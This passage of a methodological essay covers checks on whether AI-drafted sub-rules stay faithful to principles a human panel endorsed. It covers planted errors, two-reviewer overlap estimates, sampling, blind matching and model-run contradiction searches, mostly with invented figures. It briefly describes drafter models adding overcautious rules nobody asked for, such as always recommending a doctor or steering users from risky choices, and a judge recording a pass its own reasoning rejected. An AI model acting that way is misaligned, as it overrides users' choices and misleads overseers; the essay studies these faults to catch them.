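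None of the six studies asked people to compare a drafted rule with an endorsed principle. The annotators in He and colleagues' study did make that comparison, but the study compared methods of rewriting rules and didn't vary how people reviewed them. The PolicyPad experts accepted every suggested rule, but that doesn't show whether they missed errors, because nobody had established which rules they should have refused.

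Tao and colleagues' design could easily be adapted to test directly whether reviewers catch errors in drafted rules. Reviewers could see eight sub-rules for the health principle, four that carry out the panel's commitments and four that add something beyond them, with one commitment left out. Half of the reviewers would have to name the commitment behind each rule they kept, and some would write their own list of requirements before seeing the draft. The panel would have to agree on which rules were unfaithful before the test began, because it is the only authority on what it endorsed.

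## Measuring a review with planted errors, second reviewers and samples

An experiment can show how well reviewers in general catch unfaithful rules. A developer also needs to know how many errors its own reviewers missed in a particular draft. Software engineers, ecologists and psychologists have long estimated things they couldn't count directly, and four of their methods suit a drafted expansion. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

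| Check | What the developer does | Can it find added content? | Can it find dropped content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Puts known errors into the draft and counts how many the reviewers catch | Yes | Yes, if some of the planted errors are deletions |
| Second reviewer | Has two people search separately and compares their lists | Yes | Yes, if both compare the draft with the source |
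| Sampling | Has reviewers read a random selection | Yes, by sampling the draft | Only by sampling the source |
| Blind matching | Has people match unlabeled sub-rules to principles | Partly | Only if a listed commitment ends up with no sub-rule |

### Planting errors

Before the review, someone puts 20 errors into the draft and keeps a list of them. The reviewers, who don't have the list, find 12 of the planted errors and 18 genuine ones. They caught 60% of the planted errors, so if they also caught 60% of the genuine ones, then

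genuine errors ≈ 18 / (12/20) = 30

and 12 genuine errors remain in the draft.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues trace this estimate to Harlan Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting defects in a program before testing it (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, 2001). A year earlier, Gerald Weinberg had suggested planting bugs to keep programmers alert. He took the idea from radar surveillance, where false aircraft on the screen kept operators attentive. A reviewer who knows that some of the two hundred example answers contain planted errors will probably read them more carefully too. This helps the review, but its detection rate may overstate the share of errors caught in later reviews with no planted errors.

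The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones. Briand and colleagues cite Musa and colleagues (1984), who argued that planted defects are much easier to find. If reviewers caught 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the genuine ones, the 18 genuine errors they found would be out of 60, so 42 would remain instead of 12. Catching a crude planted rule such as "always recommend the most expensive treatment" would reveal little about whether reviewers notice a subtler error such as "Recommend a doctor in every answer".

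Mistakes that drafters have really made are a better source of planted errors. In the inspection experiments that Briand and colleagues analyzed, researchers took errors that writers had made while drafting the documents and put them back in for inspectors to find. A developer could collect the errors that panels have identified in earlier drafts. The change from "discourage and oppose" torture to not "promote or condone" it would be a good one to plant, since most of the annotators in He and colleagues' study missed it.

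Planting an omission means deleting something. The developer picks a commitment that the draft does carry out, removes the sub-rule, and sees whether anyone reports that it is missing. The scenarios, examples and rubric line for that sub-rule have to go too, because a leftover example about refusals would give the deletion away. It is also worth counting the two kinds of error separately. Here are the same 20 planted errors and 18 genuine finds, divided by kind:

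| | Planted | Planted errors caught | Genuine errors found | Estimated genuine total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 10 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Omissions | 10 | 3 | 6 | 20 | 14 |

The overall total is now about 33, close to 30. But almost all the remaining errors are omissions, so the developer should spend any extra review time comparing the source with the draft rather than rereading the draft.

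You can only delete a rule for a commitment that someone wrote down. If the panel's notes don't mention risky choices, the estimate doesn't measure whether reviewers would have noticed that gap.

A draft of only five sub-rules is also too small to hide 20 planted errors, so a developer would have to plant them across many examples or pool several drafts. Even 20 planted errors give only a rough estimate. A review that catches 12 of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which would put the total number of genuine errors between roughly 22 and 50. After the review, someone has to remove every planted error that survived and restore every deleted rule.

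### Two reviewers and the errors they share

The second method came from counting animals. The biologist C.G. Johannes Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate the number of plaice, a kind of flatfish. An ecologist catches some animals, marks them, releases them and later catches some more. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of the population.

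In a review, the errors that the first reviewer finds correspond to the marked animals. Briand and colleagues report that Basin applied the idea to two software testers in 1973, and that in 1993 Eick and colleagues first used it for inspections, in which engineers read a document to look for defects.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a draft, another finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If she finds half of all errors, her 15 are half of 30:

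total errors ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain. These errors are all genuine, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether planted errors are realistic. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently. *Double‐Observer Line Transect Methods*, on counting animals with two observers, identifies the same assumption in Petersen's estimate. The calculation also works best when all errors are equally easy to find.

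Two people who read the same AI draft are unlikely to meet either condition. Suppose the draft contains 40 errors, of which the first reviewer finds 20 and the second finds 15. If they were independent, they would have about 7 or 8 errors in common. But both reviewers tend to notice the same errors, such as a clumsy example, and overlook the same ones, such as the missing rule about risky choices. So they have 10 in common, and the formula gives an estimate of 30 errors in total. Since the reviewers found 25 different errors between them, the developer concludes that 5 remain, when the true number is 15.

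This bias is hard to detect from the two lists. Two reviewers may find the same errors because they found nearly all of them or because the draft influenced them both in the same way. In the vaccine study, people who saw GPT-4's labels agreed with one another much more than people who worked alone, and anyone estimating from overlap would have mistaken that agreement for thoroughness.

A good way to reduce the shared influence is for both reviewers to list the panel's commitments from the notes before opening the draft, and then to look for both additions and omissions. If one reviewer looks only for additions and the other only for omissions, they will find fewer errors in common, so the estimate will be too high. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero.

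False alarms also inflate the estimated total. If 5 of the errors that only the first reviewer reported were permitted choices, she found 15 genuine errors, and the estimate falls from 30 to 22 or 23. The panel should decide which reported errors are genuine before anyone calculates the estimate. Someone also has to decide when two reports concern the same error, because one reviewer may object to the doctor rule and the other to the sentence about doctors in the hay fever example. In the inspection data, two people went through all the lists to merge such duplicates.

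Those data are among the closest in software to the review of drafted rules. Professionals at NASA read documents of 16 to 27 pages describing in ordinary language what a system had to do. Each document contained between 15 and 29 known defects, and six to eight people read it separately. The defects included omissions and extraneous content, which are close to dropped and added content. Briand and colleagues took smaller groups of these inspectors, estimated the number of defects from each group's findings, and compared the estimates with the known totals. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. Briand and colleagues recommend a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

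*Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) is more favorable to the case of exactly two reviewers. In its large simulation, an estimate that allows the two to differ in ability worked well when its assumptions held. Using that estimate to decide whether to repeat an inspection also led to better decisions than never repeating one. But simulated inspectors share only the influences that a researcher builds in, and people reading the same fluent draft may share more and so miss the same errors. I would therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of 5 remaining errors gives the developer good reason to review again, but an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the draft is clean.

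The developer could instead ask the reviewers what share of the errors they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' own estimates of their effectiveness had a median error of zero. Those inspectors were checking documents written by people, though. The vaccine workers became more confident after seeing GPT-4's suggestions, so reviewers' own estimates may be less reliable for AI drafts.

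### Reading a sample

An expansion can contain thousands of examples, too many for anyone to read. Suppose reviewers read 300 that the developer picked at random and find no errors. The rest may still contain errors, but the clean sample limits how common they are likely to be. If a share *p* of all the examples contain an error, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 4.9%. An error rate above 1% would therefore produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For large clean samples, dividing 3 by the number of examples read gives approximately this upper limit.

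This assumes that reviewers notice every error they read. If they catch only 60%, a clean sample shows that the rate of errors they would catch is below 1%, so the rate of all errors is below about 1% / 0.6, or 1.7%. The 60% could be estimated from planted errors, with the same uncertainty. If the true detection rate were only 36%, the bound would be 2.8%.

A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. When each catches 60% independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%, and the bound falls to about 1.2%. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's guide to working with AI tools, similarly calculates that two independent tools that each catch 55% of defects catch about 80% together. In its more extreme example, the tool that built a document caught practically none of its own false citations, arithmetic slips and similar errors, while a separate auditing tool caught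 practically all of them, so the first tool adds practically nothing to the second.

Each reviewer's list of errors is also worth keeping, not just the number. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for estimating the defect rate and the detection rate when there is no record of which defects both inspectors found. Its comparison with the two-reviewer method starts from the expectation that such a record should make the estimates more precise.

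Dividing by 0.6 is reasonable only if reviewers miss errors more or less at random, and for unfaithful rules they probably don't. A reviewer who thinks recommending a doctor is good practice will approve it in all 300 examples. A 60% detection rate might then mean that reviewers nearly always catch some kinds of error and never catch the others. If they find no errors in a sample, the kinds they never catch could still be in every example.

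A low overall rate of bad examples can also hide a serious problem. With 10,000 examples, a rate just below 1% allows almost 100 bad ones, and all of them could concern people who refuse insulin. The developer could draw a separate sample for each sub-rule, but with five sub-rules and 300 examples each, reviewing all 1,500 would take 50 hours at two minutes an example.

To find omissions, the developer has to sample the endorsers' statements rather than the draft, because a missing sub-rule has no examples to draw. A reviewer picks statements at random and looks for a sub-rule that carries out each one. If all 300 statements in a sample have one, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of all the statements lack one, with the same correction for reviewer mistakes. The health panel recorded only four commitments, so a reviewer can check all of them. Sampling becomes useful when a project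 collects hundreds or thousands of statements.

Before drawing a sample, the developer has to decide which statements the draft was supposed to carry out. The organizers of the 2023 public constitution, for example, kept only the statements that scored above a threshold. Sampling from those statements would test the drafting much better than sampling from everything the public submitted, which would turn up many statements the organizers left out on purpose. This sample would not test their choice of threshold.

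A sample that turns up no problems can still miss a commitment that only a few people mentioned. If 2 of 1,000 statements concern risky choices, a sample of 300 has about an even chance of including neither. The sample also covers only what people wrote down. To find what they took for granted, the developer could pick some endorsers at random and ask them, before they see any draft, what the assistant should say to the man with diabetes who decides against insulin.

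### Matching sub-rules to principles without labels

Reviewers usually see each sub-rule listed under the principle it is supposed to carry out, and the heading suggests that the two belong together. In blind matching, the developer removes the headings, shuffles the sub-rules and asks people to match each one to a principle.

Psychologists check questionnaires this way. In 1991 Anderson and Gerbing, in *Predicting the Performance of Measures in a Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, tried it with two groups of 20 people. The participants saw definitions of five personality traits and 35 statements in random order. They had to assign each statement to a trait, so for "I take dares just for fun" the right answer was thrill-seeking. Two indices summarize the result for each statement:

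- **Substantive agreement** is the share of judges who choose the intended trait.
- **Substantive validity** is the number who choose the intended trait, minus the number who choose the most popular wrong one, divided by the number of judges.

Suppose 20 people sort a sub-rule. If 14 choose the intended principle, 4 choose the same other principle and 2 choose something else, the first index is 14/20 = 0.70 and the second is (14 − 4)/20 = 0.50. If the six who disagreed had split evenly among three other principles, the second index would be 0.60. The second index shows whether a rule resembles one other principle in particular or is just unclear.

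Anderson and Gerbing found that substantive validity helped predict which statements would pass a later statistical test of whether people's answers grouped together as intended. The values were also reproducible across the two groups of judges.

To set benchmarks for these scores, Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019), in *Content Validation Guidelines*, recruited 6,240 people online to test 112 published workplace questionnaires with this method and a similar one. Scores averaged 0.79 for agreement and 0.57 for validity. Compared with the whole set, 0.70 for agreement and 0.50 for validity are both weak. But when the alternatives were closely related to the intended concept, the same scores counted as moderate and strong, respectively, because similar concepts are harder to tell apart. The health panel's four commitments are closely related, so the lenient standard seems fairer for them.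 But these benchmarks are for averages across a whole questionnaire. With 20 judges, a score of 0.70 for a single sub-rule could reflect a true agreement rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

Whether blind matching exposes added content depends on the alternatives people can choose. If they can choose only among the four commitments, they will probably match "Recommend a doctor in every answer" to "give people the information they need to decide", and the addition will look supported. The developer should therefore also offer "none of these" and some principles that the panel never endorsed, such as "protect people from harm". If 13 of the 20 people choose "protect people from harm" and 4 choose the commitment about information, the share choosing the intended commitment is 0.20, and subtracting the share choosing the alternative gives −0.45. These low scores make the problem obvious. Colquitt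 and colleagues suggest choosing alternatives that people understand well and that aren't just a part of the intended concept.

Some rules carry out two commitments at once, and forcing people to choose one makes such a rule look ambiguous. Hinkin and Tracey's method, the other one that Colquitt and colleagues tested, avoids this. Judges use a scale to rate how well each item fits every definition, so a rule can score highly on two.

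Matching shows that a rule is related to a principle, but not that the principle supports everything in the rule. Everyone might match "never mention the treatment again" to "accept a refusal", although it goes further than the panel asked. Both rewrites of the torture rule, one about not condoning torture and one about condemning it, would probably also score close to 1.0. Blind matching can catch the doctor rule, which comes from a different concern, but it will often miss a rule that takes an endorsed commitment too far or weakens it.

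Anderson and Gerbing preferred untrained judges who resembled the people who would later answer the questionnaire. Colquitt and colleagues add that experts may recognize an item and sort it from memory without comparing it with the definition. A developer's employees might do the same with rules they helped draft. Panel members who haven't seen the draft would be better judges, and they know what they meant by the principles they endorsed.

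This check mostly misses dropped content. If no one assigns a sub-rule to "Do all this even when the choice is risky", the empty category reveals the omission, but only because that commitment was on the list. Colquitt and colleagues stress that neither index measures whether the items leave out part of a concept. They suggest asking expert judges to rate how fully the items cover the definition and to propose any that are missing, which they think requires a detailed definition. For an endorsed principle, the experts are the people who endorsed it, and the recorded commitments supply the detail.

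Doing some kind of check doesn't guarantee good items. Of the 56 articles that introduced the questionnaires, 33 reported no check of their content, but the questionnaires whose creators did report one scored no better on average. Those whose creators used Hinkin and Tracey's method did score better on three of the four measures, although only seven articles used it.

### Uses on text that models wrote

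Nobody seems to have published work that uses planted errors, overlapping reviewers or blind matching to check the fidelity of a model-drafted AI policy. The closest work is on questionnaires, some of them about AI.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) used Anderson and Gerbing's method and both indices. Over four rounds, 24 students and recent graduates in Singapore sorted items about how people think when they use AI into five categories. Repeated rounds are a sensible way to fix unclear items, but if a developer revised sub-rules until people matched them correctly, the later scores would be a weaker test, because the developer would have chosen wording that scored well. Using new judges and including some unrevised sub-rules would help.

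*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, published in October 2026, is more closely related to AI values but used a less blind check. Seven researchers judged whether the scale's items captured the idea it was meant to measure. All had published on value alignment or on developing questionnaires, but two didn't rate themselves as expert in either.

In *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024), seven experts rated model-written and human-written test items mixed in random order. The experts knew that the set contained both kinds. They rated each scenario as necessary, useful but not necessary, or neither, and an item met the threshold only if at least six of them called it necessary. Asking whether an item is necessary could also help in a fidelity review. A reviewer might well call "Recommend a doctor in every answer"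 useful, but would find it harder to call it necessary for respecting people's decisions.

A model can also do the sorting. *The use of GPT-4o and Other Large Language Models* (2024) describes asking GPT-4o to sort 48 shuffled items into assertiveness, interpersonal control and interaction management. The results suggested that the categories overlapped. Another version of the prompt let the model leave items uncategorized, an option that a search for added content needs.

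Automated filtering before a review can change which items the reviewers see. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, had two open models write questionnaire items about five personality traits, each divided into four attributes, and kept 32,000 of them. Software then compared the items' meanings, removed redundant or unstable ones and assembled short forms for experts to review. Brooks repeated this process on the same items with five different models representing their meanings. The main forms typically shared only 6 of their 40 items, although each form that the software could assemble covered every attribute.

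At an earlier stage, the software sometimes removed every item for an attribute, even as a summary measure of how well the remaining items matched the intended structure improved. No experts took part, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed. A developer who uses software to filter thousands of drafted scenarios before review could lose every scenario about dangerous refusals in the same way. Planting errors in the filtered draft, or sampling from it, wouldn't reveal the loss. The developer would have to plant errors before the filter runs and check that the filtered draft still covers each of the panel's commitments.

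## Checks run by models and checks of behavior

People can read only a sample of a large set of drafted rules and examples, but a model can read all of it several times for a few dollars. Researchers have had models search rules for contradictions, compare rubrics and rewrite unclear criteria. A developer can also use a model to check behavior by comparing which replies pass under the principle with which pass under the rules drafted from it.

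### Searching for contradictions

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, built a tool called VeriSpec and tried it on the August 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. One contradiction it found concerns a user who pastes in code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and reply with only the code. One rule is that the model must not change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, and another is that code should normally run. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't. Both rules are sensible, so someone who read them one at a time would have no reason to object.

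VeriSpec works in four steps:

1. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, marks each statement that prescribes how the model should behave. OpenAI had already marked 279 passages and Claude Code added 126, which gave 405 rules.
2. For each rule, Claude Code records when the rule applies, what it requires, how much authority it has, and any examples or exceptions that a reader needs in order to interpret it.
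3. The tool sorts the rules by topic and authority into 32 groups. Comparing every pair of rules would take over 80,000 comparisons, nearly all between unrelated rules. Rules with different authority don't need comparing, because the one with more authority wins.
4. Another model, Claude Opus 5, searches each group for contradictions. To report one, it has to describe a specific situation, explain why no reply could satisfy both rules, and explain why the context doesn't resolve the conflict.

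Opus 5 went through every group five times and reported 13 different candidates. Two reviewers judged each one separately, discussed their disagreements, and confirmed 5. The search cost about $56. OpenAI's Model Spec developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

Xie and colleagues also had Opus 5 search in simpler ways:

| What Opus 5 received | Did it have to justify each report? | Reported | Confirmed |
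|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
| Rules grouped by topic | No | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by section of the document | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic (VeriSpec) | Yes | 13 | 5 |

Asking for a justification made the results much easier to review. Most of the false reports were about conflicts that an exception or example in the document already resolved. A reviewer who had to find 3 real problems among 221 reports would soon stop reading carefully.

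The study can't show how many contradictions VeriSpec missed, because nobody knows how many the Model Spec contains. Xie and colleagues say the number of candidates leveled off at the fifth run, but that was the last run, so a sixth might have found more. One of the five confirmed contradictions is also debatable. In it, a parent who has put her child at risk asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mom. One rule permits the model to be polite to avoid worsening concerns about self-image, and another forbids flattery. A model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, because the first permits politeness but doesn't require it.

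### Why a consistent draft can be unfaithful

VeriSpec compares rules with one another, not with anything people endorsed. It might still find a conflict in the invented health draft. Suppose a man says he doesn't want to see a doctor. "Do not reargue after a refusal" requires the assistant to drop the subject, but "Recommend a doctor in every answer" requires it to raise the subject again.

A contradiction like this is evidence that the draft contains a requirement that isn't in the panel's principle. If the principle allows at least one reply in every situation, and each sub-rule requires only what the principle already requires, that reply satisfies all the sub-rules, so they can't contradict one another. If the panel's own commitments conflict, though, a faithful draft will contain the same conflict, and a reviewer who removes it makes a decision that belongs to the panel.

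Most additions don't cause contradictions. For example, "Mention the clinic's opening hours in every answer" probably wouldn't conflict with anything in the health draft. Removing a rule can't create a contradiction, so even a draft with no rules would pass a check for contradictions.

In one VeriSpec check that comes closer to testing fidelity, software confirms that each of the 405 marked statements has exactly one extracted rule. The same check on the health draft would find a commitment with no sub-rule, if someone had listed the commitment. But the check only confirms that a rule exists, so a rule that weakened the statement would pass.

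Xie and colleagues didn't try this, but a developer could adapt VeriSpec's main search by replacing one side of each comparison with the source. For each sub-rule, the model would have to describe a reply that the panel's principle allows and the sub-rule forbids. For each commitment, it would have to describe one that satisfies every sub-rule but breaks the commitment. For the commitment about risky choices, it might describe a reply to the man with diabetes that explains three kinds of insulin, recommends a doctor, and never mentions that he can decline treatment. A reviewer could then judge a specific reply instead of a general claim that something is missing.

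### Scoring one rubric against another

In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, a model judge compares a rubric that a model learned from comments with an expert-level reference rubric. The judge scores the learned rubric from 0 to 10 on recall (how well it covers the reference's concerns) and on precision (how well it avoids adding others). Refining the rubrics raised recall by an average of 1.17 points and lowered precision by 0.19, but results varied widely by field. In health, recall rose by 3.8 points, while in cybersecurity, precision fell by about 1.

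The judge is instructed to ignore differences in wording and level of detail when the underlying concern matches. This makes sense for comparing rubrics from different sources. But "accept a refusal" and "accept an informed refusal" have the same underlying concern, as do opposing torture and not condoning it, so the judge could miss the kind of change that a fidelity review most needs to find. A recall score of 7 also doesn't show which commitment is missing. The paper acknowledges that its model-based scoring of comments needs more validation against people, and its rubric scores need the same.

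Asking the model for evidence would be more useful than asking it for a score. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes ways to combine language models with software that applies fixed rules. In one, the model must support each statement about a document with an exact quotation, and the software checks that the quotation appears in the document.

In a fidelity review, the model would quote the panel's words in support of each sub-rule. If it invented a quotation to support the doctor rule, the software would detect it. But it could also quote "give people the information they need to decide", which is in the panel's notes but doesn't support mentioning a doctor every time. A person would have to judge whether the quotation supports the rule. Requiring exact quotations can also lower accuracy when the model is weak. When Handschuh and colleagues used a small open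 model to extract facts, the requirement led the software to reject correct answers, and accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

### A complete check before adoption

Handschuh and colleagues also propose that a model may write a formal rule, but a person should adopt it only after a check that is "complete for the faults that matter", meaning that it catches every fault of the relevant kinds.

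In one example, a policy requires a receipt for expense claims above 500 francs. A model turns the policy into code. Software then checks that the code is valid, uses only the permitted terms and gives the right answer in test cases the model hasn't seen. It also reports which decisions the new rule would change. In all five trials, the model produced a rule that passed all six hidden cases, three times on the first attempt and twice after one repair.

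The check works because people can say in advance what counts as a mistake. But Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a draft can pass every test case and still be wrong about a situation the cases don't cover. They say that without a complete check, a draft can only be a starting point for review.

By that standard, a model's expansion of a principle in ordinary language can only start a review, because no known check catches every addition and omission. But software can fully check some of the bookkeeping. It can find sub-rules without a label and commitments without a sub-rule, and it can confirm that every line of the rubric refers to a sub-rule still in the draft and that every quotation from the panel is exact.

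It makes sense to leave these checks to ordinary software. In a comparison by Handschuh and colleagues, software found every structural fault they had planted in sets of rules. When a rule could never apply, models reviewing code and prompts that contained 64 rules noticed it in only two or three cases out of ten.

*Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar partial check for rewording. The system writes workplace rules in five parts: whom the rule covers, what triggers it, what it requires, what evidence counts and what procedure follows. When a model polishes the text, an automatic guard rejects any version that loses an essential part. A guard like this could protect the phrase "even when the choice is risky" if someone had listed it as essential, but it might still let "must" become "may", since all the parts would be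 present.

### More agreement among judges, but not with people

A developer could also look for unclear rules by having several model judges apply them and seeing where the judges disagree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether a model can then fix those rules without human help.

They split existing rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and had five model judges from three companies apply them to sample texts. For each rubric, they picked the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each of these once, after seeing the texts the judges disagreed on and the judges' reasons. The judges then graded new texts with the original and the edited rubrics. For comparison, Opus 5.5 also rewrote an equal number of other criteria chosen at random.

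Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can be used with several raters. They measured the judges' agreement with people differently for each dataset, so the numbers in the last column aren't on the same scale.

| Dataset | What the judges graded | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
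| SummEval | News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | Answers to medical questions | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat | Replies in conversations | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the rise in agreement on SummEval, from 0.577 to 0.646, met the standard that Han and Kim had set for a real effect. Rewriting random criteria left agreement there at 0.572, so it mattered which criteria the editor rewrote. But the judges did not agree more with the experts who had rated the same summaries. The 95% interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible.

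Neither kind of agreement clearly changed on the other two datasets. The fall of 0.023 on HealthBench could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the editor changed only 5 of its 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the cases.

The SummEval result probably arose because the editor had no way to know which reading of an unclear criterion the experts held. It could have made the criterion clear enough for all the judges to follow, but picked the wrong reading. The same could happen to "do not press one choice on them" if an editor settled the judges' disagreement by ruling that "most people start with the spray" counts as pressure. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria mean. In a fidelity review, the panel would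 decide what an unclear criterion means.

Han and Kim also found a simpler kind of mistake during preparation. One criterion passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions, but two of the judges passed a response made up entirely of follow-up questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response should fail and then recorded a pass. Several of the health panel's commitments are also about what not to do, so a developer should test the judge on a few obvious cases before relying on it.

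### Comparing verdicts under the principle and the expansion

None of these checks shows directly how an expansion changes what counts as a good reply. To test this, a developer can collect scenarios with a reply to each and have a model judge every reply twice. The model is given only the source principle and the panel's recorded commitments the first time, and only the expansion the second time. People then read the replies whose verdicts changed.

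The replies stay the same here, so only the judge and the two texts can affect the verdict. In PolicyPad, by contrast, rerunning scenarios produces new replies for each new version of a policy.

Suppose the developer does this for the health assistant with 200 scenarios:

| | Passes under the expansion | Fails under the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under the principle | 131 | 17 |
| Fails under the principle | 7 | 45 |

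The verdict changes in 24 of the 200 scenarios. At two minutes each, a reviewer can read these 24 in 48 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for all 200.

The direction of a change suggests what caused it. The 17 replies that pass under the principle but fail under the expansion may point to added content. For example, 12 of them might simply not mention a doctor. The 7 that fail under the principle but pass under the expansion may point to dropped content. Perhaps 4 of them steer someone away from a risky choice. The panel's fourth commitment rules this out, but no sub-rule mentions it. The other 8 changes might be permitted choices or mistakes by the judge.

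Mistakes could account for a large share of the 24, because judges don't always give the same verdict twice. When Han and Kim repeated their HealthBench runs with the original rubric, between 0% and 8.6% of verdicts differed between two runs, depending on the judge. At 8.6%, about 17 of the 200 verdicts would change even if the two texts were identical. The developer should run the judge twice on the principle alone to see how many verdicts change by chance. Taking the majority of three runs would also help. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, as Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed a verdict in that test and was one of the two judges that passed the response full of follow-up questions.

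Layout can matter too. On SummEval, just presenting the original rubric as a list of smaller criteria lowered agreement among Han and Kim's judges by 0.021. A fair comparison would show the judge the principle and its expansion in similar layouts.

The judge also needs a third answer, "the text doesn't settle this". Handschuh and colleagues insist that a system keep an unclear judgment separate from a failed call or a badly formatted reply. In a fidelity review, if a case is unclear under the principle but clear under the expansion, the drafter made a choice. A judge that must answer yes or no has to guess in these cases, and when its guess matches the expansion, the drafter's choice will look like agreement with the principle.

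The 176 unchanged verdicts aren't evidence that the rest of the draft is faithful. He and colleagues found that model judges lean toward broad readings of short rules, so a judge might decide that respecting people's choices includes recommending a doctor. The doctor rule would then change no verdicts. Having people also read a random sample of the unchanged cases would help, but if they read 20 and find no problems, more than 20 of the 176 could still have one.

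### Tests that a model writes

A model can write the 200 scenarios quickly. *SpecEval* used models to build a set of 20 prompts for each of 118 statements in guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One model proposed situations that might test a statement and wrote prompts for them. A second model answered, and a third rated the answer from 1 to 5. The first model used the ratings to choose what to try next. The researchers then picked prompts whose answers had a spread of ratings, so that the final set would draw out both good and bad answers.

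GPT-4.1 played all three roles in writing the prompts, and people checked only a small random sample for quality and realism. This check can remove poor or unrealistic prompts, but it can't reveal a situation that GPT-4.1 never generated.

One result also shows why people need to read the explanations behind the scores. Under one statement in OpenAI's guidelines, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, include a disclaimer, and give only generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked them as violating the statement. *SpecEval* concludes that the judges followed the statement's narrow wording rather than its spirit, and that the wording is at fault.

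If we treat "prevent imminent harm" as the principle and the rest as its expansion, the CPR instructions pass under the principle and fail under the expansion. A developer would want to find this kind of changed verdict. The scores alone gave the opposite impression, that most models weren't trying to prevent harm.

### Reconstructing the source

An older test works in the opposite direction. According to *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compressed people's choices between pairs of answers into a list of written principles, then tested whether the principles could reconstruct those choices. If they can, the list has kept much of the information in the data. But like the rules that OpenAI's automated loop inferred from rankings, such a list can predict people's choices without giving their reasons.

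The same idea could work for an expansion. A model that hasn't seen the panel's principle would read the five sub-rules and write a few lines on what their authors seem to care about. Panel members would then compare those lines with their own. For the health draft, the lines would probably include advice to see a doctor and leave out risky choices, and panel members would notice both differences much more easily there than in two hundred example answers. Handschuh and colleagues recommend a similar check when a model translates a person's question into a formal request. The main safeguard, they say, is to show the person a translation back into ordinary words.

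A model might spoil this test by adding values a health panel would be likely to hold. If it wrote "respect people's choices, including risky ones" from general knowledge, it would hide the omission.

### When one model does everything

Suppose a single model drafts the health assistant's rules, writes the 200 scenarios and judges the replies. If it tends to treat refusals as harmless, it may leave out the commitment about risky choices and write scenarios about hay fever and colds, and nearly all the verdicts may then match. The developer would see three steps that agree, although all three rest on the same assumption.

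Suppose a model has a 30% chance of overlooking the commitment at any one step. If the three steps failed independently, all three would overlook it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they always failed together, all three would overlook it 30% of the time. When one model performs all three steps, the rate is probably somewhere between these figures, but nobody has measured it.

Some evidence suggests that related models judge alike. On SummEval, Han and Kim's three Claude judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.71, while three small models from different companies agreed at 0.58. The Claude judges also agreed more on the other two datasets, but by a smaller margin. The two groups also differed in model size, so coming from the same company may not fully explain the gap. Han and Kim note that their editor was also a Claude model and may have favored wording that the Claude judges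 read in the same way.

Xie and colleagues also note that tests for disagreement between models miss a defect in a specification if every model happens to resolve it the same way.

### Bringing in outside information

The easiest remedy is to use models from different companies for drafting, writing scenarios and judging. This should remove some shared habits, but the models can still make the same mistakes. Han and Kim's panel included models from three companies, and its members moved closer to one another but not to the experts. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found similar contradictions. This could mean that both models found the contradictions that were there, or that both missed the same ones.

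Scenarios written by the endorsers are a stronger remedy because they add information that no model supplied. Before seeing the draft, forty panel members could each write five scenarios, each with a reply they would accept and one they wouldn't. The developer could ask for at least one scenario about each commitment, and one in which an overcautious assistant would give the wrong reply. Somebody in the group would be much more likely to think of a person who refuses insulin.

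The members' verdicts could also replace the judge's reading of the principle. The developer would then compare what people accept with what passes under the expansion, so the judge's broad reading would no longer matter. If the forty members split 22 to 18 over a reply, the principle probably leaves that case open, and the developer should label the rule for that case as a choice.

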